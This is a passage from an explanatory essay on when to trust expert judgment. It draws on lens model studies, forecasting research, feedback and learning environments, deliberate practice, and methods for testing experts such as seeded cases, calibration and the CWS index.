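- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. Suppose some houses have a fine view, which the researcher left off his list. If buyers pay extra for the view and the agent allows for it, both prices and guesses will be higher than the sums predict, and C will be positive.

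In an invented example, the agent guesses two things about each house. The cues predict the first, this month's sale price, well (R_e = 0.9), but they predict the second, its gain in value over the next ten years, poorly (R_e = 0.3). On both tasks, G is 0.9, R_s is 0.8, and C is 0, which removes the second half of the equation. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65 for the sale prices and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.22 for the gains.

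The last column of the table converts each correlation into a more familiar figure, the chance that she ranks two randomly chosen houses in the right order. (The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r_a)/π, and it assumes that guesses and outcomes both follow bell curves.)

| Task | R_e | R_s | Accuracy, r_a | Ranks two houses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This month's price | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 72% |
| This month's price, perfectly consistent | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 80% |
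| Ten-year gain | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Ten-year gain, perfectly consistent | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 59% |

The agent weights the cues equally well and is equally consistent on both tasks, but on the second she does only a little better than chance. Perfect consistency would raise her accuracy there only to 0.27, and adding perfect weights would raise it only to 0.30, because accuracy cannot exceed R_e when C is 0. An employer who wants better ten-year forecasts should look for better cues instead of paying to train her.

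A low R_e can also mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong cues. He calculates R_e from the cues on his list, and simple weights miss any cue that matters only in combination with another. For example, a study of the neonatal nurses that used a short list of textbook signs might have found an R_e of 0.3. If G and R_s were again 0.9 and 0.8, but the nurses were also responding to real signs that the list left out, C might be 0.5. Their accuracy would then be 0.50, with more than half of it coming from the second half of the equation. So a low R_e is good evidence of a poor environment only if the researcher has asked the experts what they look at and tried those cues too.

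### The averages across 259 tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly.

| | All tasks | Tasks with novices | Tasks with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, r_a | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
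| Environmental predictability, R_e | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Matching, G | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of what is left over, C | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

An average accuracy of 0.55 is fairly high. By the formula above, it means ranking two cases correctly about 69 percent of the time.

Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and these were less predictable than the ones researchers gave to novices, so the experts' lower average does not show that experience makes people worse. After allowing for R_e and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant difference between experts and novices in accuracy or matching, though the experts were more consistent. The experts' higher C suggests that they used information the researchers had left out, like the agent who noticed the view. But part of that gap may be artificial, because many laboratory papers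 did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0 in those cases.

One result seems to contradict the house example. Across the 259 tasks, accuracy correlated at 0.77 with matching, at 0.52 with consistency and at only 0.40 with environmental predictability. Karelaia and Hogarth accept that environmental predictability limits accuracy, but they conclude that it explains little of the difference in accuracy between studies. The judge's strategy and how consistently he applied it mattered more.

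This is probably because of the tasks that researchers chose. More than 200 of them were laboratory tasks, mostly with novices, in which the experimenter often invented the cues and decided how well they would predict. Few experimenters would bother to test people on something nearly unpredictable, so R_e was usually high, and the participants differed mainly in how well they had worked out the task. The averages therefore don't weaken the case for checking validity first, but they do show that people can judge badly even in a valid environment.

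The 48 field studies suggest that low validity reduces accuracy more than the house example implies. R_e and R_s correlated at 0.52 in these studies, so people tended to be less consistent where the environment was less predictable. If the estate agent's consistency fell to 0.6 when she turned to ten-year gains, her accuracy would drop from 0.22 to 0.16. The laboratory studies showed no such relationship, and the correlation across 45 field tasks can't establish why people were less consistent in less predictable environments. They may keep trying new rules when they can't find one that works.

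### Temperature, rain and hail

Weather forecasting is a better test of how much the task matters, because the forecasters are all trained professionals and the outcome is never in dispute. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) analyzed temperature and precipitation forecasts and found that they were highly accurate and that the forecasters agreed closely with each other. The forecasters did better than the computer model in operational use at the time and about as well as a linear regression, which is a weighted sum like the one in the lens model.

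Accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was a very good indicator of how accurately people would forecast it. Choosing a more predictable question would therefore have made a forecast more reliable than finding the best forecaster would have.

This result differs from Karelaia and Hogarth's but is compatible with it. The forecasters had similar training and saw similar information, so they probably differed little in matching and consistency, which would leave R_e to account for most of the variation. Karelaia and Hogarth's studies mixed students who had barely grasped a task with people who had mastered one. So among competent people who do the same job, the question being judged matters more than who judges it, but in a group with mixed skill, one has to consider both.

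Forecasters find hail harder to predict, a problem Stewart had studied with another team in an experiment published in 1989. Stewart and colleagues attribute the accuracy of routine forecasts partly to high-quality information and partly to guidance from a computer model. Forecasters probably have less of both for hail, which can fall on one side of a town for ten minutes and miss the other. A forecaster who predicts temperature very well may still have little information for predicting hail.

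### Forecasting politics

Political forecasting is the hardest case for this check because researchers disagree about whether any such cues exist. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-range forecasts of political and economic events and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, it was clear after fifteen years that the experts, though highly educated and experienced, had forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

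Because the experts so consistently failed to do better than novices, Kahneman and Klein conclude that the problem lies in the environment. They call the task "simply impossible" because large-scale historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask the reader to imagine that the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can know how. They describe both long-range political forecasting and predicting the price of individual stocks as "to a good approximation" zero-validity environments.

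If experts do no better than novices, their experience has not helped them, but the situation may still contain valid cues that neither group has learned. For example, clinical psychologists gained almost nothing from years of practice, yet simple formulas outperformed them, so valid cues must have been present. People need feedback to learn such cues, and it can take years to arrive, as it does for someone who forecasts the next ten years of Chinese politics.

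The thought experiment has a similar limit. It shows that small accidents can change the course of a century, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know who will rule a country in 2060. But other long-range questions depend much less on accidents. A demographer can say with some confidence how many Italians will be over 70 in 2060, because nearly all of them have already been born.

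### What the forecasting tournaments found

Later evidence comes from four tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the 2010s. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), which Tetlock co-wrote, summarizes the results. Thousands of people estimated the probability of events such as the UN General Assembly recognizing a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Each year the organizers named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

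The organizers measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) defines this score for a yes-or-no question as twice the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5 on every question.

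A high rank in one year is weak evidence of skill. If 1,000 people each call five coin tosses, about 31 of them will get all five right by chance. The superforecasters became more accurate the next year, whereas most of them would have fallen back toward the average if they had only been lucky. Mellers and colleagues also cite a 2016 comparison in which superforecasters did roughly 30 percent better than US intelligence analysts on the same questions.

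A forecaster can beat others year after year even when no cues predict the outcome, if the others are overconfident. When forecasting coin tosses, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5, while someone who picks a side at random and claims to be 90 percent sure averages 0.82, where lower scores are better. But other people's overconfidence can't fully explain the superforecasters' success, because the superforecasters also made finer distinctions between probabilities than other forecasters did. If nothing had predicted the outcomes, those distinctions would have been noise and would have tended to make their scores worse.

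The superforecasters' success may be partly due to their teams, which shared more information and discussed questions more than ordinary teams did. This matters to anyone who wants to hire a single superforecaster, but the success is still evidence that the situation contained predictive cues, because even a team can't find cues that don't exist.

So politics contains valid cues, at least over months. A forecasting tournament season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein, while Tetlock's earlier experts made long-term forecasts. The tournaments don't refute Kahneman and Klein's claim, which was about the long term, but they do show that "zero validity" is a poor label for a whole subject such as politics. The label should apply to a particular question over a particular period, and it usually means only that nobody has yet found cues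 that work. Kahneman and Klein leave some room for this, saying that formulas can sometimes use weak regularities in low-validity situations to do better than chance.

The tournaments also provide only limited support for trusting intuition. The superforecasters were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, which were too varied for anyone to master. They revised their forecasts often and reviewed their successes and failures together afterwards. Their results show that deliberate work can predict some political events a few months ahead, but not that a diplomat's immediate feeling about an election is based on the same cues.

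### Estimating validity when nobody knows it

Most people who rely on an expert have no lens model study to consult, but they can still ask whether any person or machine has beaten a simple baseline on new cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know how far to trust a nurse's feeling about which patients will return within 30 days of going home. If 15 percent of patients return, predicting that nobody will is right 85 percent of the time, so a nurse who is right 80 percent of the time has not yet shown that any cues predict who returns. If she gives probabilities, the fair comparison is with a forecast of 15 percent for every patient, which has an average Brier score of 0.255 (lower is better). Beating the 0.5 that comes from always forecasting 50 percent would not show that such cues exist.

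The cases have to be new because almost anyone can find a pattern in old ones. If a hospital tries 200 facts about last year's patients, several will by chance correlate with which patients came back, and a formula built on them will look accurate until the hospital tries it on this year's patients. Experts can make the same mistake when they explain past cases. So the hospital should write down the nurse's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

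The check also needs enough cases. With an accuracy of 0.65, about 16 cases give an 80 percent chance of telling skill from luck at the usual 5 percent threshold. With an accuracy of 0.22, it takes about 165. Twenty forecasts with no sign of skill are therefore strong evidence against a very valid environment but little evidence against a weakly valid one. A success is also more informative than a failure. If one nurse or formula clearly beats the baseline, the environment is valid for everybody, even if most people haven't learned to use it. If ten nurses fail, there may be nothing to learn, or they may never have found out which patients came back.

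If nobody has recorded how often an expert's predictions were right, the best substitute is to consider what causes the outcome and whether the expert could observe those causes beforehand, as Kahneman and Klein do with burning buildings and share prices. For example, a patient who will soon be back in hospital may already be confused about her pills or have nobody at home to help her, so it is reasonable to guess that a nurse could notice signs of the risk. This reasoning is much weaker evidence than a record, since people can invent a plausible cause for almost anything, but it can show whether a record would be worth collecting.

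Any answer applies only to the period tested. A nurse who can tell which patients will be back within a month has not shown that she can tell which will be back within five years, when new illnesses, a move or a bereavement may matter more than anything she saw on the ward. The tournament results likewise cover less than a year. When an expert with a good short-range record makes a long-range forecast, people should treat it as a new task and ask for a record of long-range forecasts.

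Cues can also stop predicting the outcome. Suppose the hospital notices that patients who live alone often come back, and starts sending someone to visit them at home. If the visits help, fewer of those patients will return, and a nurse who still worries most about them will be wrong more often, even though she had been right for years. The hospital should therefore compare the nurse with the baseline again, using only patients who went home after the visits began. Signs of careful work may likewise become less reliable once developers train AI systems to produce them.

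## Checking whether the expert has had feedback to learn from

Once there is reason to think that valid cues exist, the next check is whether the expert has had a chance to learn them. A hospital patient may show many signs that they will soon be readmitted, but a nurse could work on the ward for twenty years without learning any of these signs if nobody tells her which patients returned.

For the nurse to learn much, her feedback has to meet four requirements.

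- It is prompt. If she hears in June about a patient who went home in March, she has probably forgotten what she noticed about him.
- It is unambiguous. "He came back within 30 days" can prove her wrong, while "he didn't do very well" fits almost any prediction.
- It concerns the judgment in question. A grateful letter from the family shows that she was kind to the patient, but not that she judged his risk correctly.
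- It covers the cases she dismissed. If she hears only about patients she was worried about, she never discovers the ones she wrongly thought safe.

Weather forecasters get feedback that meets all four. Larrick and Feiler point out that a forecaster learns within 24 hours whether it rained, even if she didn't predict rain, and that rain is defined the same way every day. They contrast her with emergency physicians, who see how a patient does in the first few hours but seldom what happens over the following months. If a physician does get news later, other doctors' treatment and the patient's own behavior have already affected the result. The patients who come back are also not typical of those she treated, so they can mislead her about how well her treatment works.

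### Kind and wicked environments

In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for recognizing typhoid fever early. He believed the tongue's appearance was a sign of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients himself by not washing his hands between them.

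Robin Hogarth took this story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas and used it in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where missing, delayed or misleading feedback can lead people to learn the wrong lessons. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and each outcome is linked to the judgment or action it should correct. The story is an old anecdote, but it shows that plentiful feedback is not enough. The physician had plenty, and every new case made him more confident. To discover his mistake, he would have had to compare these patients with others whose tongues he had not touched.

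Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the distinction more exact. They separate the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which the person applies what they learned. An environment is kind if the cases in the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their example is a personnel manager who has learned from past employees how well a test predicts performance and now uses the test on new applicants.

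| How the two settings differ | What happened | What the manager gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Some kinds of applicant are missing from his experience | He never hired anyone who scored below 10 | He doesn't know how low scorers would have performed |
| Some kinds of past employee no longer apply | The local university lowered its standards, and he hasn't heard | He expects excellent candidates who are no longer there |
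| Something altered the past results | The people he hired had excellent mentors | He credits the test with what the mentors achieved |
| The settings have nothing relevant in common | He went by applicants' looks, which are unrelated to performance | He has learned nothing he can use |

Hogarth and colleagues note that someone in a kind but very noisy environment may predict less accurately than someone in a mildly wicked one. But random errors, unlike systematic ones, tend to cancel out over many cases. If the manager hires another 500 people who all scored above 10 and all had mentors, he will become more certain of his conclusions, but they will be no more accurate.

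Knowing about the problem doesn't solve it either. A manager who realizes that he has never seen how low scorers perform still has to guess, and Hogarth and colleagues say it is unclear even in principle how he should correct for the missing cases. People usually assume that new cases will be like the old ones.

### Why confidence survives failure

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people have great confidence in their judgment when studies had repeatedly found it to be poor. One would expect experience to make people more modest. Einhorn and Hogarth argued that people usually judge in order to act, and that their actions affect which results they see and how good those results look.

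Hiring shows how this happens. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and half of them would succeed at it without help. A manager chooses 20. He thinks he is choosing carefully, but his choices are no better than random, so about 10 of the 20 would succeed without help. The company then trains its new employees, which raises their success rate to 80 percent.

| | The 20 he hired | The 80 he rejected |
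|---|---|---|
| Would succeed without training | 10 | 40 |
| Would succeed with training | 16 | 64 |

If a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants and 16 of them succeed, he may conclude that he is a good judge of people. But he never learns how the 80 he rejected would have done. If 64 of them would also have succeeded once hired and trained, then 20 applicants chosen at random would have done just as well on average.

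Now suppose that a manager at another company is skilled at choosing applicants, but her company offers no training. She also chooses 20 from 100 applicants, half of whom would succeed, and 14 of her choices do. That is four more than expected by chance, while the first manager did no better than chance, but anyone who compares their records will prefer him.

Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, restate the argument and name two other features of a task that can make a judge look good. One is the base rate. If 90 of the 100 applicants would have succeeded anyway, a manager who picks at random will see about 18 successes in 20 without any training program. The other is the selection ratio, the share of applicants he accepts. Suppose that half the applicants would succeed and that his ratings correlate with their later performance at 0.3, which is modest skill. If he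 hires his top 20 out of 100, about 67 percent will succeed. If the company needs 80 people, the success rate falls to about 54 percent, although he is exactly as skilled as before.[^2]

Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined such features with the accuracy of the judge, and found that people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment, and stay that way, under a wide range of conditions. They also thought memory contributes to the problem, because people tend to remember how often something happened, not how often it could have happened. The manager can easily remember "I've found 16 good people," but to tell whether this shows skill, he would have to think about people who never worked for him.

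Experts can usually break this pattern only by sometimes acting against their own judgment, which is risky. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. They tip well, but perhaps because of the service. To find out, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. This experiment would lose him money only if his judgment is good, but he can't know whether it is until he has tried. For a doctor, the same experiment might mean withholding treatment from someone she believes is ill.

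Other gaps in feedback bias judgment in a particular direction. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who estimate demand from past sales. If stock is left at the end of the month, a manager knows exactly how much customers wanted, but if everything sold, she knows only that they wanted at least that much. Suppose customers want 60 coats in one month, 100 in the next and 140 in the third, and she stocks 100 each month. She sells 60, 100 and 100, an average of 87, although demand averaged 100. If she then stocks 87 each month and demand repeats, her average sales fall to 78. In experiments by Feiler, Tong and Larrick, people underestimated demand in this way even when they knew the basic principles of supply chains and earned money for accuracy.

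A bad first experience can also cut off feedback, which psychologists call the "hot stove" effect. If a manager tries a new process and it goes badly, he drops it and never learns whether he was just unlucky. If it goes well by luck, he keeps using it and soon finds out that he was lucky. So experience corrects experts more reliably when they wrongly like something than when they wrongly dislike it.

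People may cope with missing feedback better than all this suggests. *Constructivist Coding* (2007) reports an experiment in which people who had learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. They had filled the gaps with their general knowledge of the task instead of just recording the outcomes they saw. This works well if that knowledge is right. In later experiments with a simulated recruitment task, participants who started with false beliefs kept them, because they imagined results for the rejected applicants that fitted those beliefs. Participants whose task was to learn rather than to make the best hires took on more applicants and corrected their beliefs. Selective feedback therefore seems most harmful to experts who start with false beliefs and, like most professionals, have to get good results from the first day.

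### Years of experience

If feedback matters this much, years of experience should be a poor measure of skill in professions where feedback is weak. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Systematic Review*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) collected studies that related physicians' knowledge and quality of care to their age or years in practice. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *More experienced physicians provide poorer quality medical care?*, the review covered 62 evaluations from 59 articles. Performance declined with experience in 52 percent of the evaluations and improved in only one.

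Many of the studies measured whether physicians followed current standards, for example on cancer screening, so this result does not show that doctors get worse at recognizing illness. A doctor who qualified 30 years ago learned different standards, and she gets little feedback on the new ones because a patient who misses a screening test usually feels fine. She may still be better than her younger colleagues at noticing that a child is seriously ill.

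The cause of the decline is also unclear. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) lists several things that change together over a medical career. Memory may weaken with age, knowledge from medical school fades or goes out of date, the physician sees more patients, and she may specialize and lose skills she no longer uses. A study that counts only years in practice cannot separate these effects, so experience with patients could be improving her judgment while the other changes make it worse.

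Some experienced doctors do have better results. *The Impact of Emergency Physician Seniority on Clinical Efficiency* compared emergency physicians at three hospitals. Those with more than ten years of experience took longer to decide on prescriptions and on where patients should go next, ordered fewer diagnostic procedures, and had fewer patients die in the emergency department. The researchers could adjust for only a few of the differences between the doctors' patients, so the lower death rate may not be due to experience. But the difference appeared in an outcome that emergency physicians see for themselves within hours, unlike the later outcomes that Larrick and Feiler complained about.

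Psychotherapists have a harder time learning from their results. A client may improve because of the therapy, a new job or the passage of time, and one who stops coming may be cured or disappointed. In *Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2014), Terence Tracey and colleagues argued that therapists do not become more effective with experience, and that a lack of good feedback is a main reason. Clara Hill and colleagues replied in 2017 that expertise in therapy includes more than clients' outcomes, such as how therapists think about a case and behave in the session. These are worth studying, but someone choosing a therapist mostly wants to know whether she will get better, and she can't tell that from a therapist's skillful manner.

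The disagreement is partly about treatment, while intuitive judgment matters more directly in diagnosis and prediction, where experience seems to help a little. In their 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Paul Spengler and Lois Pilipis found that clinicians with more experience were more accurate by about 0.15 standard deviations. If one picked a more experienced and a less experienced clinician at random, the more experienced one would be more accurate about 54 percent of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. This result favors experience a little more than Garb's earlier review of clinical psychologists did, but it hardly justifies letting the more experienced clinician decide when two disagree.

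### Practice that improves performance

Even prompt, clear feedback does not guarantee that people learn. In *Expertise*, Collins describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which 72 business students each made 20 offers for an imaginary company and saw the result each time. In the usual version of this problem, the company is worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner and 50% more to the buyer, but only the owner knows the value. The owner accepts any offer that is at least what the company is worth to him.

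Suppose a student offers $60. The owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to him, which makes it worth $30 on average. It is then worth $45 to the student, who has paid $60 for it. Any other offer also loses a quarter of the price on average, so the best offer is $0. Only five of the 72 students worked this out.

The students probably missed the lesson because of chance. A student who offered $60 every time would buy the company about 12 times in 20 and make a profit on about four of those purchases. Each result clearly showed whether one purchase had made a profit, but a student had to combine many results to see that the policy was bad. Collins presents the experiment as a case in which people had the conditions for expertise and still did not develop it. But 20 attempts is very little practice compared with a career, so the experiment may show only that people learn slowly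 from noisy results.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson studied what kind of practice produces the best performers. As Larrick and Feiler summarize his work, people in many fields need about ten years or 10,000 hours of practice to reach the highest level, but hours alone are not enough. Most people stop improving once they can do the task comfortably. For example, a tennis player who spends 10,000 hours beating beginners becomes very good only at that.

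Ericsson thinks people need "deliberate practice" to keep improving. They work consciously on a specific task that they don't already do well and that will matter later, such as hitting a new shot in tennis or recognizing the signs of an unfamiliar disease. They get quick, accurate feedback and attend to the cues that teachers and textbooks in the field have identified as important. Seeing 30 ordinary colds in a day hardly counts as practice in this sense, but a doctor comes close to it by studying 30 chest X-rays of a rare disease, writing down a diagnosis for each and then checking the answers.

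The 10,000-hour figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. Researchers got it by identifying experts and counting how long they had practiced. People with little talent tend to give up early, so Larrick and Feiler suggest treating it as the time a gifted person typically needs. Individuals also vary a great deal, and some chess players have become grandmasters in about 3,000 hours. Many useful intuitions take much less practice. Kahneman and Klein note that a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats.

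The main reply to Ericsson is that deliberate practice explains less than he claimed. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the available studies in 2014 and found that it accounted for 26 percent of the differences in performance in games, 21 percent in music and 18 percent in sports, but less than 1 percent in professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies included activities that did not meet his definition. He had a point, because it is much easier to record how long a violinist practices alone than to say which hours of an accountant's week count as practice. But if deliberate practice is that hard to identify in professional work, an employer can't assume that an experienced professional has had much of it.

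Experts don't have to learn everything from their own cases. A medical student learns from thousands of patients she never met, because earlier doctors recorded what happened to them, and a pilot can practice an engine failure in a simulator. So someone with little personal feedback may still judge well if her profession has collected good feedback and trained her on it. The neonatal nurses' training program worked on this principle. But a profession can pass on its mistakes. For centuries, doctors taught each other to bleed patients, and any patient who recovered afterwards seemed to confirm that it worked.

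### Questions to ask the expert

An expert's own account of her feedback is useful if she is asked what she found out rather than how confident she feels.

1. What happened in your last ten cases? It is better to ask about the last ten than about typical ones, because people remember their successes. If she knows how only two of them ended, she has had little feedback, however long she has been doing the job.
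2. How long did it take to find out, and who told you? A laboratory result the next morning is worth more than a client's thanks a year later.
3. What happened to the cases you rejected? Many experts have never wondered. A publisher may be able to name a few rejected books that became bestsellers elsewhere, but not how many of the others failed.
4. What did people do because of your judgment? If a doctor gives antibiotics to everyone she thinks has an infection, most of them will recover, including those who never had one.
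5. How often would someone with no skill have been right? The manager with 16 successes in 20 would have needed to know that a random choice would also have produced 16.
6. What have you changed your mind about, and which cases changed it? Experts often can't list the cues they use, but someone who has learned from feedback can usually remember being surprised.

The senior partner who judged the legal memo would struggle with some of these questions. She sends back the memos she dislikes, so she never learns whether a court would have accepted their arguments. When she likes a memo, she improves it and argues for it with conviction, which may be why it wins. She could have a long record of successful memos and still be poor at predicting which arguments courts will accept.

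Misleading feedback also leaves signs that other people can notice. An expert may grow more confident every year while her recorded accuracy stays the same. She may have a separate excuse for every failure (the new salesman was going through a divorce, the next one had a bad supervisor) and credit every success to her own judgment. Her results may suddenly get worse after an apparently unrelated change, such as the end of a training program. Or two experts may do the same job equally well using opposite rules. If one recruiter always hires people who played team sports, another always avoids them, and 80 percent of each recruiter's hires succeed, their employer should find out what happens to employees after they are hired.

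[^2]: These figures assume that both the manager's ratings and the applicants' performance follow bell curves.

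## Testing an expert when there is no answer key

An expert's account of her feedback shows whether she had a chance to learn, but only a test can show whether she did. Many professionals never face one, and Weiss and Shanteau (2012), in *Decloaking the privileged expert*, call them "privileged experts". Plumbers and athletes have to keep performing well to keep their standing, whereas a privileged expert's standing rests on her education or experience, and people forgive her failed predictions. Weiss and Shanteau would instead certify experts for a single task, based on how well they perform it, and only for a fixed term.

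Tests of expert judgment are hard to design because much professional work has no answer key. Nobody can look up the right grade for an essay or the right sentence for a burglar. Testers still have four methods, from strongest to weakest: slipping cases with known answers in among the real ones, comparing the expert's stated confidence with the results, showing her the same case twice, and checking whether other experts agree with her.

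### Known answers among real cases

Even when most cases have no known answer, a few usually do. The law firm's senior partner predicts whether courts will accept the arguments in AI-written memos, and most of these arguments will never reach a court. But the firm could ask the AI system for memos on 50 old disputes that courts have already decided, change the names and dates, and mix these memos into her normal reading. She should not know which memos are part of the test, because she may read those more carefully than usual.

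The firm also has to choose a sensible mix of accepted and rejected arguments. If courts accepted the argument in 35 of the 50 disputes, she could be right 70 percent of the time by approving every memo. With 25 accepted and 25 rejected, approving every memo would make her right only half the time, and the firm could separately count how many of the rejected arguments she catches.

Suppose she is right about 35 of the 50, or 70 percent. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. This is roughly how far a result like hers typically falls from the accuracy she would have over a very large number of similar memos. That long-run accuracy is probably within two standard errors of 70 percent, so between 57 and 83 percent. This result is enough to show that she does better than a coin toss, but not that she is worse than a colleague who got 40 right. To have an 80 percent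 chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 80 percent accuracy, the firm would need about 290 memos for each lawyer.

Researchers call these planted items seeded cases. Unlike the weaker methods, seeded cases test the judgment itself, but they can't show that the partner is equally good on cases whose answers nobody knows. Disputes that reach a ruling differ from those that settle, perhaps because both sides in a dispute that reaches a ruling thought they could win. The firm should choose the old disputes that most closely resemble its current work, even if this leaves it with fewer.

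### Calibration

If the partner also states how sure she is, the firm can check her calibration, as researchers have done with weather forecasters. Suppose she makes 100 predictions. She is 90 percent sure of 40 of them and gets 30 right, which is 75 percent. She is 60 percent sure of the other 60 and gets 36 right, which is 60 percent. The firm can accept her 60 percent estimates as stated, but it should treat her 90 percent estimates as about 75 percent.

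An expert can be well calibrated and still have no skill. If courts accept 70 percent of arguments like these, a lawyer who says "70 percent" about every memo will be perfectly calibrated even if she cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. So the firm should also check whether she gives higher figures to the arguments that succeed than to those that fail.

Roger Cooke developed a method that tests calibration with seeded questions about quantities. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the low figure and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one. One question, put to 48 experts, was how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 had contained salmonella. The answer was 200. A well-calibrated expert's ranges contain the true value 90 percent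 of the time, so on ten questions she should miss about once. Her chance of missing four or more is about 1 percent.

Most experts do much worse than this. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected results from 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 seeded questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of calibration at the usual 5 percent threshold. Each expert answered only a few questions, so some who passed may also have been poorly calibrated.

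Some experts really are better than others at judging how much they know. Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, although the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

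Identifying the best expert is harder. In a study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seeded questions. Cooke and colleagues used 13 of the questions to decide how much weight each expert should get, and repeated this for all 560 possible sets of 13. Seven of the experts each got all the weight with some sets and none with others, even though any two sets differed by at most three questions. An employer with 16 seeded questions should therefore be slow to pick a single best expert.

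### Repeated cases

Testers who have no answers at all can still check an expert's consistency by showing the expert the same case twice. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of heart failure at 40 percent and later puts it at 65 percent from the same information, both estimates can't be right. Mellers and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Skånér, Strender and Bring, who asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases based on real patients. Five of the cases appeared twice. The two estimates differed by 10 points or less in 62 percent of the pairs, by 11 to 20 points in 25 percent, and by more than 20 points in 13 percent.

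The test works only if the expert doesn't remember the case, so testers should leave some time between the two showings and change a few unimportant details. The cases should also be moderately difficult, because almost any doctor will make the same judgment twice about a patient who is obviously healthy.

Inconsistency makes an expert's judgments less accurate even when the expert knows what to look for. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, compared experts' hiring judgments with formulas that weighted the information about applicants at random. Across three datasets with 847 cases in total, formulas that kept the same random weights for every applicant reliably did better than the experts. This is probably because it is known which direction is better for most facts in an applicant's file, as with higher test scores, so almost any fixed weights will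 be somewhat useful. The experts may have had better weights in mind, but they seem to have lost the benefit by changing them from one applicant to the next.

### The CWS index

As with the pig judges, consistency alone does not prove skill. Weiss and Shanteau dealt with this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), which introduced the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau or CWS index. They argued that an expert must do two things, respond differently to different cases and respond similarly to similar ones. The index divides the first by the second:

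CWS = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on the same case

Suppose three raters each score four AI answers out of 10, and score them again a month later.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 8, 7 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | 9, 9 | 12.17 | 0.25 | 49 |
| Rater B | 8, 5 | 5, 7 | 4, 6 | 9, 6 | 2.17 | 3.25 | 0.67 |
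| Rater C | 3, 3 | 9, 8 | 5, 5 | 6, 7 | 10.83 | 0.25 | 43 |

The calculation for Rater A goes as follows.

1. Average her two scores for each answer, which gives 7.5, 5, 3.5 and 9. The average of these is 6.25.
2. Square each answer's distance from 6.25 and add up the squares, which gives 18.25. Multiply by 2, because each answer has two scores, and divide by 3, one less than the number of answers. Her discrimination is 12.17.
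3. For each answer, square the difference between the two scores and halve it. This gives 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. Add these up and divide by 4, the number of answers. Her inconsistency is 0.25.
4. Divide 12.17 by 0.25, which gives about 49.

In the first round, Rater B's scores matched Rater A's except for a one-point difference on the third answer, so the two would look equally good from that round alone. The second round shows that B's scores vary more for the same answer than his averages vary between answers, so his ratio is below 1. Random scoring typically gives a ratio of around 1, though with only four answers the ratio would exceed 6.6 about one time in 20.

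With so few answers, the exact figure means little. If Rater A had given the fourth answer an 8 instead of a 9 the second time, her ratio would have fallen from 49 to 28. A real test needs many more cases, and even then a difference like the one between A's 49 and C's 43 would not matter.

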